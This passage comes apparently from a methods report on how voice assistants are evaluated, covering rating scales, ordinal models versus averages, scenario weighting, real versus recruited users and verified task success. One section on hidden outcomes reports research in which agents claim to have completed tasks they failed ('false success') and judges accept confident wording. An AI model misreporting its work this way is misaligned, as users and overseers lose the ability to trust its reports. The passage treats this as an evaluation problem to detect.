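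Each participant in this study rated only one conversation, so they could not know what most ratings would be. The advice about most ratings would suit someone who scores many conversations, but in practice it discouraged these participants from using 1 or 6, even when that was their honest opinion. This may have narrowed the gaps between the best and worst assistants, but the study had no comparison group without the instruction.

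The word "typical" causes a different problem because participants have to compare the assistant with others they know, and those will change. An assistant that seemed exceptional in 2025 may seem typical a year or two later, so its score could fall even if the form stayed the same.

The seven assistants can still be compared fairly with each other because they were all rated on the same form, but their scores can't be compared fairly with those from other studies. A score of 4 here meant typical performance, but with the satisfaction labels suggested above it would mean "slightly satisfied". Converting both scales to percentages would not fix this, because it would change the numbers but not what they mean.

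*Designing questionnaires*, a healthcare survey with 2,400 responses, shows how much the rating scale can affect results. On a question about nurses, respondents gave the top rating 80% of the time on a scale with three labelled options, but only 48% of the time on a scale from 0 to 10. If two hospitals used different scales, someone comparing these figures might conclude that one had far better nurses.

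The wording of the question also affects ratings. On the same 0 to 10 scale, 67% of answers were a 10 when the question was about whether the person would return, compared with 52% when it was about quality. So it may matter that participants in the voice study rated "Overall Recommendation", which is called "Overall Satisfaction" in the published results. A team repeating the study should copy the form, including its instructions, rather than rely on the name in the results table.

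### How the top of the scale hides differences

A ceiling effect occurs when so many participants give the top score that the ratings no longer distinguish between good and very good. The instructions asked participants to reserve a 6 for outstanding experiences, but this did not entirely prevent the effect. GPT-4o-audio-preview averaged 5.37 for understanding across 114 participants. Even if everyone else gave it a 5, at least 42 participants (37%) must have given it a 6 to produce that average.

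The overall ratings show a milder version in the standard deviations calculated earlier, about 0.97 for GPT-4o-audio-preview and 1.64 for Ultravox.

We can estimate how much of this difference comes from the ceiling with a simple model. Suppose opinions of the two assistants follow bell curves of the same width, and participants round their opinions to the nearest point on the scale, so opinions beyond the ends become a 1 or a 6. A bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.95 reproduces the average and spread of Ultravox's ratings. Moving that curve up until the average rating matches GPT-4o-audio-preview's 4.98 reduces the standard deviation of the ratings to about 1.3.

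On these assumptions, the ceiling explains about half of the difference in spread. The rest may have arisen because participants really agreed more about the better assistant, or because the instructions kept some of them from giving a 6. In the model, the ceiling also shrinks the gap between the two assistants, from about 2.2 points of opinion to 1.64 points of rating.

A pilot will usually reveal a ceiling effect. If a large share of participants choose the top score, the team can make the top label more demanding, for example by adding "extremely satisfied" above "very satisfied". It should do this before the main study, because changing the scale partway through would make the early and late ratings incomparable.

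### The dispute over averaging

Ratings are ordered categories. A 5 is better than a 4, but the steps between scores may not be equal. In the voice study, the step from 2 to 3 separated a frustrating assistant from a typical one, while the step from 5 to 6 separated an impressive assistant from an outstanding one. Averaging the ratings treats these two steps as the same size.

Researchers routinely treat the steps on a Likert scale as equal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a survey of research on computer-generated text in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales did this, and only one justified it.

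An invented example shows when the assumption matters. A hundred participants rate each of two assistants:

| Score | Assistant A | Assistant B | A: this score or higher | B: this score or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 99 | 90 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 95 | 83 |
| 4 | 40 | 21 | 80 | 71 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Both assistants average 4.24, but few people would call them equally good. Assistant A is dependable, while B delights 30 participants but gets a 1 or a 2 from 17. Counting the step from 5 to 6 as two points instead of one puts B ahead by 0.20, while doing the same for the step from 2 to 3 puts A ahead by 0.12.

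### The cumulative model

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue that researchers should stop treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers. In the three psychology journals they surveyed, every article that analysed ordered categories treated them this way. They showed that the practice can produce a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. Averaging ratings from several questions did not solve the problem.

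They recommend a *cumulative model*, which assumes that each participant has an opinion somewhere on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly. Thresholds divide that scale into regions, one for each score. With six scores there are five thresholds, and the data determine how far apart they are. The probability that a participant gives a score of k or lower is:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((τₖ − μ) / σ)

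Here τₖ is the threshold between scores k and k + 1, μ is the average opinion of the assistant, and σ is the standard deviation of those opinions. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This version is called ordered probit. Ordered logit replaces Φ(x) with 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve of similar shape. The probability of one particular score is the difference between two neighbouring values:

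P(rating = k) = P(rating ≤ k) − P(rating ≤ k − 1)

The hidden scale has no natural units, so the analyst can set μ = 0 and σ = 1 for assistant A. The thresholds that fit A's ratings are then about −2.33, −1.64, −0.84, 0.25 and 1.28. For example, the predicted share of 5s is Φ(1.28) − Φ(0.25) = 0.90 − 0.60, or 30%, as in the table.

With the same thresholds, μ = 0.25 and σ = 2 reproduce assistant B's ratings. The predicted share of 6s is 1 − Φ((1.28 − 0.25) / 2), or about 30%. In the model, B's average opinion is therefore a quarter of a standard deviation above A's, although their average ratings are equal. If B's average opinion were 0.1 instead, it would still be above A's, but B's average rating would be lower. Liddell and Kruschke describe this kind of reversal. With only 100 participants per assistant, though, the standard error of the difference in average opinion is also about 0.25,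 so this difference would be weak evidence that people prefer B.

Such disagreements arise mainly when opinions about one assistant vary more than opinions about another, or when many ratings are at one end of the scale. Kruschke found both when he fitted the model to star ratings of 30 films in his blog post *Which movie is rated better* (2017). Some films had nearly equal averages but very different estimated opinions. For others, the two methods gave opposite rankings.

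### How much an ordinal model can gain

Howcroft and Rieser studied a more common problem, which is missing a real difference because the study is too small. They fitted cumulative models to existing ratings of computer-written text and used the results to simulate new experiments. In each, raters scored two systems whose true quality differed. They varied the size of the difference, the number of texts (50, 100 or 500), the number of ratings per text (3 or 10) and the amount of variation among raters and among texts. They ran 100 simulations for each combination and analysed the data with both a cumulative model and a model that treated the scores as evenly spaced.

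The cumulative model detected the difference more often in every setting, especially when the difference was small or the ratings were noisy. It did about as well with 50 texts as the other model did with 100.

Researchers planning a conversation study should not count on this to halve its cost. Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from a cumulative model, which gave that model an advantage it might not have with real ratings. Their simulated raters each scored 25 texts, whereas participants in the voice study each scored one conversation. Because the simulated systems always differed, the results do not show how often either method would report a difference that does not exist. Their model also assumed the same spread of opinion for every system, so it would not have accounted for the difference in spread between A and B.

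### The case for averages

Researchers largely agree that answers to a single question, such as an overall rating of a conversation, should be analysed with a method other than averaging. The usual defence of averages is that they are simple and robust. An average is on the same scale as the rating form, and its standard error is easy to calculate and works well with a hundred or so ratings, even when they don't follow a bell curve. But *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) notes that this defence mostly concerns scores that combine several questions.

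In practice, the two methods often lead to the same conclusion. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) describes a comparison in which both gave effects in the same direction and of similar size. It also reports that using cumulative models to compare means has a similar weakness to using averages. Researchers choose the hidden scale, and when one set of opinions is more spread out than the other, stretching one end of the scale can reverse the order of the means. In the example, stretching the lower end enough would put A ahead, because more participants strongly disliked B.

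Comparing the shares of participants who gave each assistant at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 6 shows whether the size of the steps between scores affects the ranking. When each step counts as 1, the average is 1 plus the sum of these shares, and changing the size of a step only changes the weight of its share. If one assistant has the larger share at every score, it will therefore have the higher average however large each step is. In the example, A has the larger share at 2, 3 and 4 and B has the larger share at 5 and 6, so the ranking depends on the size of the steps.

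Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for this pattern before comparing averages or any other single summary. They use the term *stochastic dominance* for cases where one group is ahead throughout, and provide a free web tool to test for it, which is necessary because the distributions of small samples can cross by chance.

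A team can therefore keep the average as its main result if it also publishes how many participants gave each score. A cumulative model that allows each assistant its own spread is a useful second analysis, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to fit one in R. If the two analyses lead to different conclusions, the team should describe who liked and disliked each assistant instead of announcing a winner. For the voice study, the second analysis matters most for assistants with similar averages, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Gan and colleagues released the ratings, so other researchers can run this analysis.

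## Mixing open chat with assigned tasks

An assistant's average rating also depends on what participants used it for. In the voice study, all seven assistants scored lower in tool-calling tasks than in the rest of their conversations. The gap was about 0.3 points for some and more than a full point for others, so a different mix of scenarios could have changed the ranking as well as the scores.

### What open chat reveals and hides

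In open chat, participants have no assigned goal, so the assistant has to help keep the conversation going. It may need to ask a follow-up question, return to something the participant said earlier, or notice when a topic is exhausted. Participants with a list of aims mostly direct the conversation themselves, so an assistant that only answers questions can still do well.

The drawback of open chat is that no two participants have the same conversation. One might ask for trivia while another talks about a difficult boss. Random assignment evens out such differences only when there are many conversations, and the planned 20% share gave each assistant about 22 open chats. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4, the difference between two assistants' open-chat averages would have a standard error of about 0.4, which is larger than any gap between adjacent assistants in the overall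 ranking.

Open chat also produces a narrower range of conversation than its name suggests. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) sorted conversations from an evaluation of Google's chatbot Meena by type and found that nearly all of the talk was small talk. In a small pilot, they then collected a wider range of everyday conversations, some between two people and some between a person and a chatbot. Raters preferred the conversations between people, because the chatbot lost coherence in most kinds of talk other than small talk.

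One explanation, from *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023), is that people who start a conversation usually share some idea of its purpose, while someone told only to chat with a machine has none. Today's assistants would cope far better with the wider range of conversations, but a study made up entirely of open chat would still miss any weakness that does not show up in small talk.

### What assigned tasks reveal and hide

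An assigned task gives different assistants the same request, which makes their ratings easier to compare. Researchers can also check the outcome of tool-calling tasks. But participants may be acting out a need they don't have. Someone who doesn't want to lose weight, for example, has little reason to reject a meal plan full of food they dislike. Participants also know from the scenario card exactly what to ask for, whereas people with a real problem often start with a vague idea and change their minds.

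A list of aims may also favour one style of assistant. In *Understanding User Preferences for Interaction Styles in Conversational Recommender System*, Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues (2025) showed people two scripted dialogues, matched for length and information, in which an assistant helped someone shop for clothes. The task-oriented assistant was brief and went straight to the options. The exploratory one explained its suggestions, offered alternatives and invited the shopper to say more.

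Of the 168 people who gave valid answers, 139 had a clear preference. The task-oriented dialogue was preferred by 81 of them and the exploratory one by 58, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected people who gave high ratings for usefulness and effectiveness to prefer the task-oriented dialogue, but these people more often chose the exploratory one. Of the 34 people who considered all eight of the listed system qualities important, 23 preferred the exploratory dialogue, compared with only 35 of the other 105.

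These people read a script and weren't shopping for anything, so the study doesn't show how they would rate a live conversation. It does suggest that people with the same goal can want quite different conversations. A participant who has ten minutes to meet five aims may find an assistant's questions annoying, even though they would welcome them when choosing a coat.

### How the voice study made its scenarios

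Gan and colleagues based their goal-oriented dialogues on real text chats between people and chatbots. The chats came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected on a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, which records how people used ChatGPT. A language model, GPT-4.1, turned suitable conversations into scenario cards, each with a title, two or three sentences of background and three to five goals. This produced 500 candidate cards from each collection. A second model, o4-mini, then checked the cards and improved them for use in spoken conversation.

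The filters removed conversations that required specialised knowledge, pictures or outside tools, and those on sensitive subjects. This is sensible when strangers will act out the cards, since someone who knows nothing about tax law can't hold a convincing conversation about it. But people also ask assistants difficult or private questions, and the ratings provide little evidence of how well the assistants handle them. The cards were also based on typed requests, which may differ from what people say aloud.

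For the tool-calling tasks, the researchers adapted the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that tests whether a model can choose and use the right software functions. They wrote 40 tasks:

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Travel booking | 8 |
| Working with computer files | 7 |
| Calendar | 5 |
| Shopping | 5 |
| Social media | 5 |
| Messaging | 5 |
| Job search | 4 |
| Smart home | 1 |

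Each task came with simulated accounts and data, a list of required and forbidden actions, and the state the software should end in. If participants were equally likely to get each of the 40 tasks, about 7% of all conversations under the planned mix were about computer files and 1% about controlling a home. Few people would guess those proportions for a voice assistant. So the mix of topics within a scenario type is also a design choice, even when a paper reports only the mix of types.

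The results include 284 tool-calling conversations, so each task came up about seven times, or roughly once per assistant. That is too few to tell a hard task from a weak assistant. Variation between scenarios also adds to the uncertainty of every average.

### How the mix can decide the order

An overall mean is a weighted average of the means for each scenario type:

M = Σ w·m

Here m is an assistant's mean rating for one type of scenario and w is that type's share of the conversations. The shares add up to 1. If an assistant averages 4 in tool-calling tasks and 5 elsewhere, and tool-calling tasks make up 40% of its conversations, its overall mean is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.6.

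Gan and colleagues reported separate ratings for tool-calling tasks, and subtraction gives the averages for everything else. Voxtral's 110 conversations averaged 3.982, and the 35 with tools averaged 3.03. The other 75 must therefore have averaged (110 × 3.982 − 35 × 3.03) / 75, or about 4.43. The same calculation for all seven assistants gives:

| Assistant | Tool-calling tasks | Other conversations | Difference |
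|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 4.80 | 5.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.43 | 4.77 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.27 | 4.66 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.73 | 4.55 | 0.82 |
| Voxtral | 3.03 | 4.43 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 3.52 | 3.80 | 0.28 |
| Ultravox | 2.50 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

The three open-weight models, Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral and Ultravox, lost much more in tool-calling tasks than the four commercial models did, so adding more of these tasks to the mix favours the commercial models.

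For one pair, this is enough to change the order. Voxtral led GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview by about 0.63 in other conversations but trailed by 0.49 in tool-calling tasks. The share of tool-calling tasks at which they would tie is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.49), or about 56%:

| Share of tool-calling tasks | Voxtral | GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.43 | 3.80 |
| 40% | 3.87 | 3.69 |
| 56% | 3.64 | 3.64 |
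| 80% | 3.31 | 3.58 |

Voxtral's published lead of 0.30 over GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview is partly due to chance. Only 32% of Voxtral's conversations were tool-calling tasks, compared with 41% for the other model, so Voxtral had a smaller share of the conversations in which it did badly. With the planned 40% for both, the gap falls to about 0.18. A team can prevent this by fixing the number of conversations of each type for each assistant and randomising only which participant gets which combination.

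The calculation has its own uncertainty. If the averages for each type come from different participants, the standard error of a weighted mean is:

SE(M) = √Σ(w·SE)²

The same formula works for a gap between two assistants, using the standard error of the gap within each type. The gap of 0.49 in tool-calling tasks has a standard error of 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance. Voxtral's lead elsewhere is more certain, with a standard error of about 0.23. At a 40% share, the gap of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.20, so the study doesn't show which assistant is better. The crossover point is also uncertain. The two would tie at 43% if the true tool-calling gap were one standard error larger, and at 81% if it were one standard error smaller. This is also the only one of the 21 possible pairs whose order differs between tool-calling tasks and other conversations, and some reversals will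 appear by chance when many pairs are compared.

The published counts may also be incomplete. A 40% share of 776 conversations is about 310, and a random draw would produce 284 or fewer only about 3% of the time. If the researchers left some tool-calling conversations out of the separate results, those conversations are still included in the totals and in the averages for "other conversations".

### Assigned scenarios and natural traffic

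The Speech Agent Arena uses only assigned scenarios. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched it in August 2026 to compare voice assistants head to head. According to the company's *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, each participant gets one scenario and makes two live calls, one to each of two assistants whose names are hidden. After both calls, the participant chooses the assistant they preferred and answers more specific questions. Because both assistants face the same person and scenario, an unusually hard task is less likely to put one at a disadvantage.

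There are 15 scenarios with tools and 20 without. In one with tools, the participant is a new patient booking a dental check-up. The participant's card gives a name, date of birth, phone number and member number. It also has instructions to ask for Tuesday at 9:30, take the earliest free morning if that time has gone, and then have the assistant read the booking back. The assistant plays a receptionist who can look up the patient's record, check the diary and book a slot. The scenarios without tools are simpler enquiries, such as about a swimming pool's Sunday hours and family prices, which the assistant answers from its instructions.

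These scenarios have a clear purpose and an obstacle or two, and they resemble calls that businesses receive. None of the published examples resembles open chat. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) says that all scenarios except the dental booking are private for now, so that developers can't tune their models to them. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well the scenarios match real calls.

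Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes separate rankings for scenarios with tools, scenarios without tools, and both together. The combined ranking depends on the share of conversations that involve tools. For the leading model, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* lists 768 samples and a task success rate with a 95% confidence interval from 69.4% to 79.2%. That width implies about 300 conversations with tools, or roughly 40% of the total. A company whose assistant only answers questions would do better to use the ranking for scenarios without tools.

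*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, assigned no scenarios. It collected votes from people who were already talking with voice models on ChatLab, a chat platform run by Scale. The platform occasionally offered a user two replies to what they had just said and asked which was better. Users talked for their own reasons, in their own surroundings and in more than 60 languages. About 40% of their prompts were chitchat, 33% were open questions and 8% were brainstorming, while each kind of technical task made up less than 3%. The platform didn't ask for votes on anything shorter than five seconds or on fillers such as "okay" and "thanks", so the true share of chitchat was probably higher.

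The two projects rank a pair of OpenAI models in opposite order. In the Speech Agent Arena, GPT-Realtime-1.5 ranks third of 21, ahead of the older GPT Realtime. In Voice Showdown's spoken-reply ranking of March 2026, it came last of six, behind GPT Realtime. Gosai and colleagues attribute this result to trouble with short, noisy and non-English speech. The newer model answered about 20% of non-English prompts in English, twice the rate of the older one. The projects differ in other ways too, as the Arena compares whole calls and Voice Showdown compares single replies. Still, a developer who looked only at the Arena would not have learned of this weakness.

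Natural traffic also has drawbacks. The mix of requests depends on the platform's users and can change from month to month, and rare but important requests may hardly appear. For example, people presumably have little reason to try booking a dentist on a chat platform, so their prompts are a poor test of how well a model would handle a clinic's phone calls.

### Recruited participants and real users

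Some of the best evidence on how acting out a task differs from needing help comes from Let's Go, a telephone service that gave Pittsburgh bus times when the transit authority's staff were off duty. For *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) recruited 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh to call the service from a quiet laboratory and ask about three assigned trips. The study compared 102 of these calls with 200 from the public.

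The service obtained enough information to give an answer in 80.7% of the recruited participants' calls, even though one of their assigned trips required a change of bus, which the service wasn't built to handle. The figure for real calls was only 67%. Recruited participants spoke faster, said more and stayed on the line longer. Real callers interrupted and asked for help more often, and a fifth of their opening turns contained only background noise.

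The two groups also wanted different things. Most real callers began with a route number, and many already knew which bus they wanted and only needed the time. The researchers had given the recruited participants a starting point and a destination, so they often began with a place. That task was plausible but wasn't the most common one.

Higher success rates in a study would matter less if every system gained equally. Black, Burger and colleagues, in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, found that they don't. Research teams built rival systems for the same bus service. Callers with assigned scenarios, mostly speech researchers, tried them first, and the public then used the three most stable ones in July and August 2010. The share of calls with a correct result was:

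| System | Assigned scenarios | Real callers |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

System 3 was clearly the best with assigned scenarios, but System 4 was the best with real callers. Both leads are about two and a half times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Black and colleagues traced much of the change to speech recognition. The two systems misheard about 28% of words with assigned scenarios. With real callers, this rose to 42.5% for System 3 but only to 35.7% for System 4. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made the replies easier to recognise.

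Speech recognition is now much better, so a similar test today would probably show smaller drops. But real surroundings still cause problems. In Voice Showdown, the quarter of recordings with the poorest sound had about 12% more comprehension failures, and GPT Realtime 1.5 was affected roughly twice as much as the average model. A team that can't recruit real users can at least ask some participants to call from a kitchen or a busy street.

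Both bus studies also used maps and drawings in place of most written instructions, to avoid influencing callers' wording. The voice study's cards stated each aim in full sentences, which participants could read aloud. Those sentences may be easier for assistants to interpret than people's usual requests.

### What people use assistants for

Published usage data can help a team choose its mix, although most of it covers typed conversations. Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard analyzed about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Practical guidance accounted for about 29% of use throughout. Over a year, information seeking rose from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that tutoring, one form of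 practical guidance, made up about a tenth of all messages.

OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* shows that the same three uses still lead in 2026. But requests to create, analyse or find images and other media have grown to 7.8% of messages since the company released a new image model in April. Usage depends partly on what assistants can do. People rarely ask for things that don't work, so a team about to add a booking feature will find few booking requests in its old logs.

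What people use chatbots for can also change within months. On Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Students' winter holidays explain part of that fall, so a task mix based on February's figures would have given coursework too little weight for the rest of the academic year.

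OpenAI's usage data also excludes business accounts and its coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that this probably understates business and technical use. For a voice assistant, Voice Showdown is a closer match than any of these sources. Chitchat makes up 40% of Voice Showdown, double the share of open chat in the voice study. Writing, one of the main uses of ChatGPT, isn't among Voice Showdown's leading categories.

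### Setting the weights

The weights should reflect how the team expects people to use its assistant. A clinic that wants an assistant to answer its phone might give 80% of the weight to bookings, 20% to questions about opening hours and prices, and none to open chat. For a companion app, open chat might get most of the weight. If the team has logs from an existing service, a few hundred recent conversations are usually a better guide than worldwide averages. Rare but serious errors, such as cancelling the wrong appointment, are better covered by a separate requirement than by a small weight in an average.

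The number of conversations of each type doesn't have to match that type's weight in the overall score. Suppose tool-calling tasks make up 5% of expected use. In a study with 110 conversations per assistant, 5% would be five or six, too few for a useful average. The team could run 40 instead, report their average separately, and still give them a weight of 5% in the overall score. This would make the overall score's standard error somewhat larger, because fewer conversations would be left for the common types.

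The team should report each conversation type's results separately, with the number of conversations and the standard error. Readers who expect a different kind of use can then calculate their own overall score. If the ranking of two assistants reverses within a realistic range of weights, the team should publish the weight at which it reverses, as in the example of Voxtral and GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview.

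As with the primary dimension, the team should write down the weights before it sees any ratings. Otherwise, someone who wants GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview to win could easily find a reason to give tool-calling tasks a weight of 60%.

A study may still have to change its weights later, and it should report the change. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights of its overall index for voice models along with a dated history of changes. The index began in June 2026 with three equally weighted parts. In August it gained a fourth, preference in the Speech Agent Arena, and later that month task success replaced a test of conversational timing. Each revision could change a model's score even if the model stayed the same, but readers can tell from the version number which scores they may compare. A preference study with separate results for each scenario type can also recalculate its old scores with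 the new weights, without collecting new conversations.

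## Whether task ratings match measured success

Software checked the tool-calling tasks in the voice study, so we can compare what participants thought of an assistant with what it did. The comparison has to distinguish three things. *Success* is whether the assistant did the task, for example whether the clinic's diary now contains the right appointment. *Perceived success* is whether the participant believes the assistant did it. *Satisfaction* is whether the participant liked the experience, and a caller can enjoy talking to an assistant that never made the booking. The task effectiveness rating is closest to perceived success, because it comes from the participant.

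### Verified progress in the voice study

For each tool-calling task, the study's software counted how many of the required steps the assistant had completed. Gan and colleagues averaged this share for each assistant and set it beside the ratings from the same conversations, with standard errors:

| Assistant | Steps completed | Task effectiveness (1–6) | Satisfaction (1–6) | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
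| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 67.7% ± 5.6 | 4.77 ± 0.20 | 4.80 ± 0.16 | 44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% ± 5.6 | 4.64 ± 0.21 | 4.27 ± 0.21 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% ± 6.3 | 4.34 ± 0.22 | 4.43 ± 0.22 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 55.7% ± 5.6 | 3.80 ± 0.28 | 3.52 ± 0.24 | 44 |
| Voxtral | 44.0% ± 6.8 | 2.91 ± 0.24 | 3.03 ± 0.25 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% ± 5.9 | 3.93 ± 0.26 | 3.73 ± 0.25 | 45 |
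| Ultravox | 30.1% ± 5.9 | 2.58 ± 0.29 | 2.50 ± 0.28 | 36 |

Across the seven assistants, steps completed correlate at 0.87 with satisfaction and at 0.85 with task effectiveness. Seven assistants are too few to tell whether this agreement is only moderate, as Gan and colleagues describe it, or nearly perfect. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with satisfaction runs from about 0.34 to 0.98. Leaving out Ultravox lowers that correlation to 0.77, and leaving out Qwen3-Omni raises it to 0.96.

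Random variation in the averages also normally weakens a correlation, and correcting for it would raise 0.87 to about 0.99. But both sets of figures come from the same conversations, so an assistant that happened to get easy tasks would score higher on both, which strengthens the correlation. The table supports the claim that assistants that completed more steps tended to get better ratings, but it doesn't show whether participants could tell when their own task had failed. Finding that out would require comparing success and ratings conversation by conversation.

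Gan and colleagues point out two pairs of assistants that don't fit the pattern. In one, GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview completed 19 percentage points more of the steps than Qwen3-Omni but scored 0.21 lower for satisfaction. The gap in steps is 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The satisfaction gap has a standard error of 0.35 and could easily be chance. Even so, it is surprising that GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview wasn't clearly ahead on satisfaction. Across the seven assistants, each extra 10 percentage points of steps completed went with about half a point more satisfaction, which would have given it a lead of about 0.9. Its changing voice may be why it had no such lead.

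The other pair of models provides weak evidence. GPT-4o mini's completion rate was 2.9 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's and its satisfaction score was 0.16 lower, but both differences are well within their standard errors.

Gan and colleagues don't discuss a more puzzling pair. Participants rated Qwen3-Omni a full point higher than Voxtral for task effectiveness, 2.9 times the standard error of that gap, although Qwen3-Omni completed slightly fewer steps. Both assistants used the same speech synthesiser, so the voice doesn't explain the gap. With 21 possible pairs, one such result may be luck. Participants may also have cared more about some steps than others. For example, an assistant that looks up flights and compares prices but fails to book has completed most of the steps without getting the traveller a flight.

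### The live tracker and the success bonus

The on-screen panel that marked off completed actions probably made ratings follow success more closely than they would in ordinary use. A participant who had just seen two of five steps marked off could base the effectiveness rating on the panel. At home, people can usually rely only on the assistant's statement that it sent the message or booked the table. The panel corrected most false beliefs before participants gave their ratings, so the study provides little evidence about perceived success.

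The other was the $1 bonus for completing the task, since ordinary users don't lose pay when an assistant fails. A team could measure both effects by hiding the panel from a random half of participants and offering flat pay to a random half.

### When people cannot see the outcome

Research on text agents suggests that the panel could matter a lot. Agents often report that they have finished when they haven't, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls "false success". On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among the types of agent that explicitly report completion. It was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration.

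In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users gave tasks to agents that operate a computer. When the agents handed over their work, the simulated users judged the task done in 56% of 800 failed attempts. After checking the state of the website, they judged it done in only 27%. In some of these "failures", the agent had rightly stopped at the user's request, so the figures overstate how often users were fooled. Real people may be more or less trusting than simulated users.

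In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of human judges rated conversations between agents and simulated users on a seven-point scale. Of the conversations that the panel rated 5 or higher for satisfaction, 57.5% had failed the task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so high satisfaction ratings did not predict task success. Ratings of clarity, respect, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return were no better at predicting it. Among conversations rated 5 or higher for satisfaction, the failure rate ranged from 24% in retail to 62% in airline tasks.

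This result and the 0.87 in the voice study measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The voice study compared averages for whole assistants, and its participants had a tracker. The panel in *GAUGE* judged single conversations it had not taken part in. Participants without a tracker probably fall between the two, since they at least know what they asked for.

### How the Speech Agent Arena checks success

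The Speech Agent Arena measures success separately from preference. In scenarios with tools, two language-model judges review each call. According to Artificial Analysis, the first judge decides whether the participant gave the assistant a fair test. The participant must have attempted the assigned task, made a final request that the judge can assess, and given the assistant a reasonable chance to act. Participants may change their minds within the scenario's limits.

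If the conversation is eligible, the second judge reads the transcript and the complete record of the assistant's tool calls. It checks that the assistant made every required final call, such as the one that books a slot, and made no final call that the participant didn't want. It then checks that the details the assistant entered, such as the date and name, match what the participant finally asked for aloud, even if the scenario card says something else. Looking up an account or checking the diary doesn't count as completing the task.

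Some invented calls to the dental clinic show how the rules work:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The caller accepts Wednesday at 9:00 instead of Tuesday, and the assistant books it | Success |
| The caller accepts Wednesday at 9:00, and the assistant books 10:00 | Failure |
| The assistant announces a booking but never uses the booking tool | Failure |
| The assistant books the right slot, plus another that the caller didn't request | Failure |
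| The caller forgets to ask for the booking to be read back, and the assistant books the right slot | Success |
| The caller asks about toothpaste and hangs up without requesting an appointment | Excluded |

This measure is stricter than counting completed steps, because an assistant gets no credit for a task that is 80% complete. It is also narrower than most people's idea of success, because an assistant that booked the right slot but told the caller the wrong time would pass.

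Language-model judges make mistakes too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes judges that took an agent's confident wording, or a long series of actions, as evidence that it had completed the task. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by giving the second judge the record of tool calls and instructing it to fail a tool call that ran without errors but had the wrong arguments. A team copying the method should still have people check a sample of the verdicts.

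### The Wilson interval

The *task success rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of eligible conversations. It is a proportion, and the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side works badly for proportions near 0 or 1 in small samples. Artificial Analysis uses the *Wilson score interval* instead. It contains every true success rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. The formula is:

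interval = (centre ± spread) / (1 + z²/n)

centre = p + z²/(2n)

spread = z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)) / n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of eligible conversations and z is 1.96.

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 27 of 30 eligible conversations, so p is 0.9. Then z²/n is 0.128, the centre is 0.964 and the spread is 0.125. The Wilson interval runs from (0.964 − 0.125) / 1.128 to (0.964 + 0.125) / 1.128, or about 74% to 97%. The usual method gives 79% to 101%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. If the assistant had succeeded all 30 times, the usual method would give an interval of zero width, which would imply certainty that the assistant never fails. The Wilson interval would run from 89% to 100%.

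### The risk in excluding conversations

Some exclusions are necessary, because a caller who never asks for an appointment gives the assistant no chance to book one. But if a caller gives up because of the assistant, excluding the call leaves out one of the assistant's failures.

Suppose two assistants each have 40 conversations and complete 27 tasks. The first assistant is so confusing that ten callers wander off the task or hang up before making a request. The judge excludes those ten conversations, so the assistant scores 27 out of 30, or 90%. The second assistant's callers all stay to the end, so all 40 conversations count and it scores 67.5%. The Wilson interval does not account for the effect of these exclusions, because it covers only chance variation among the conversations that remain.

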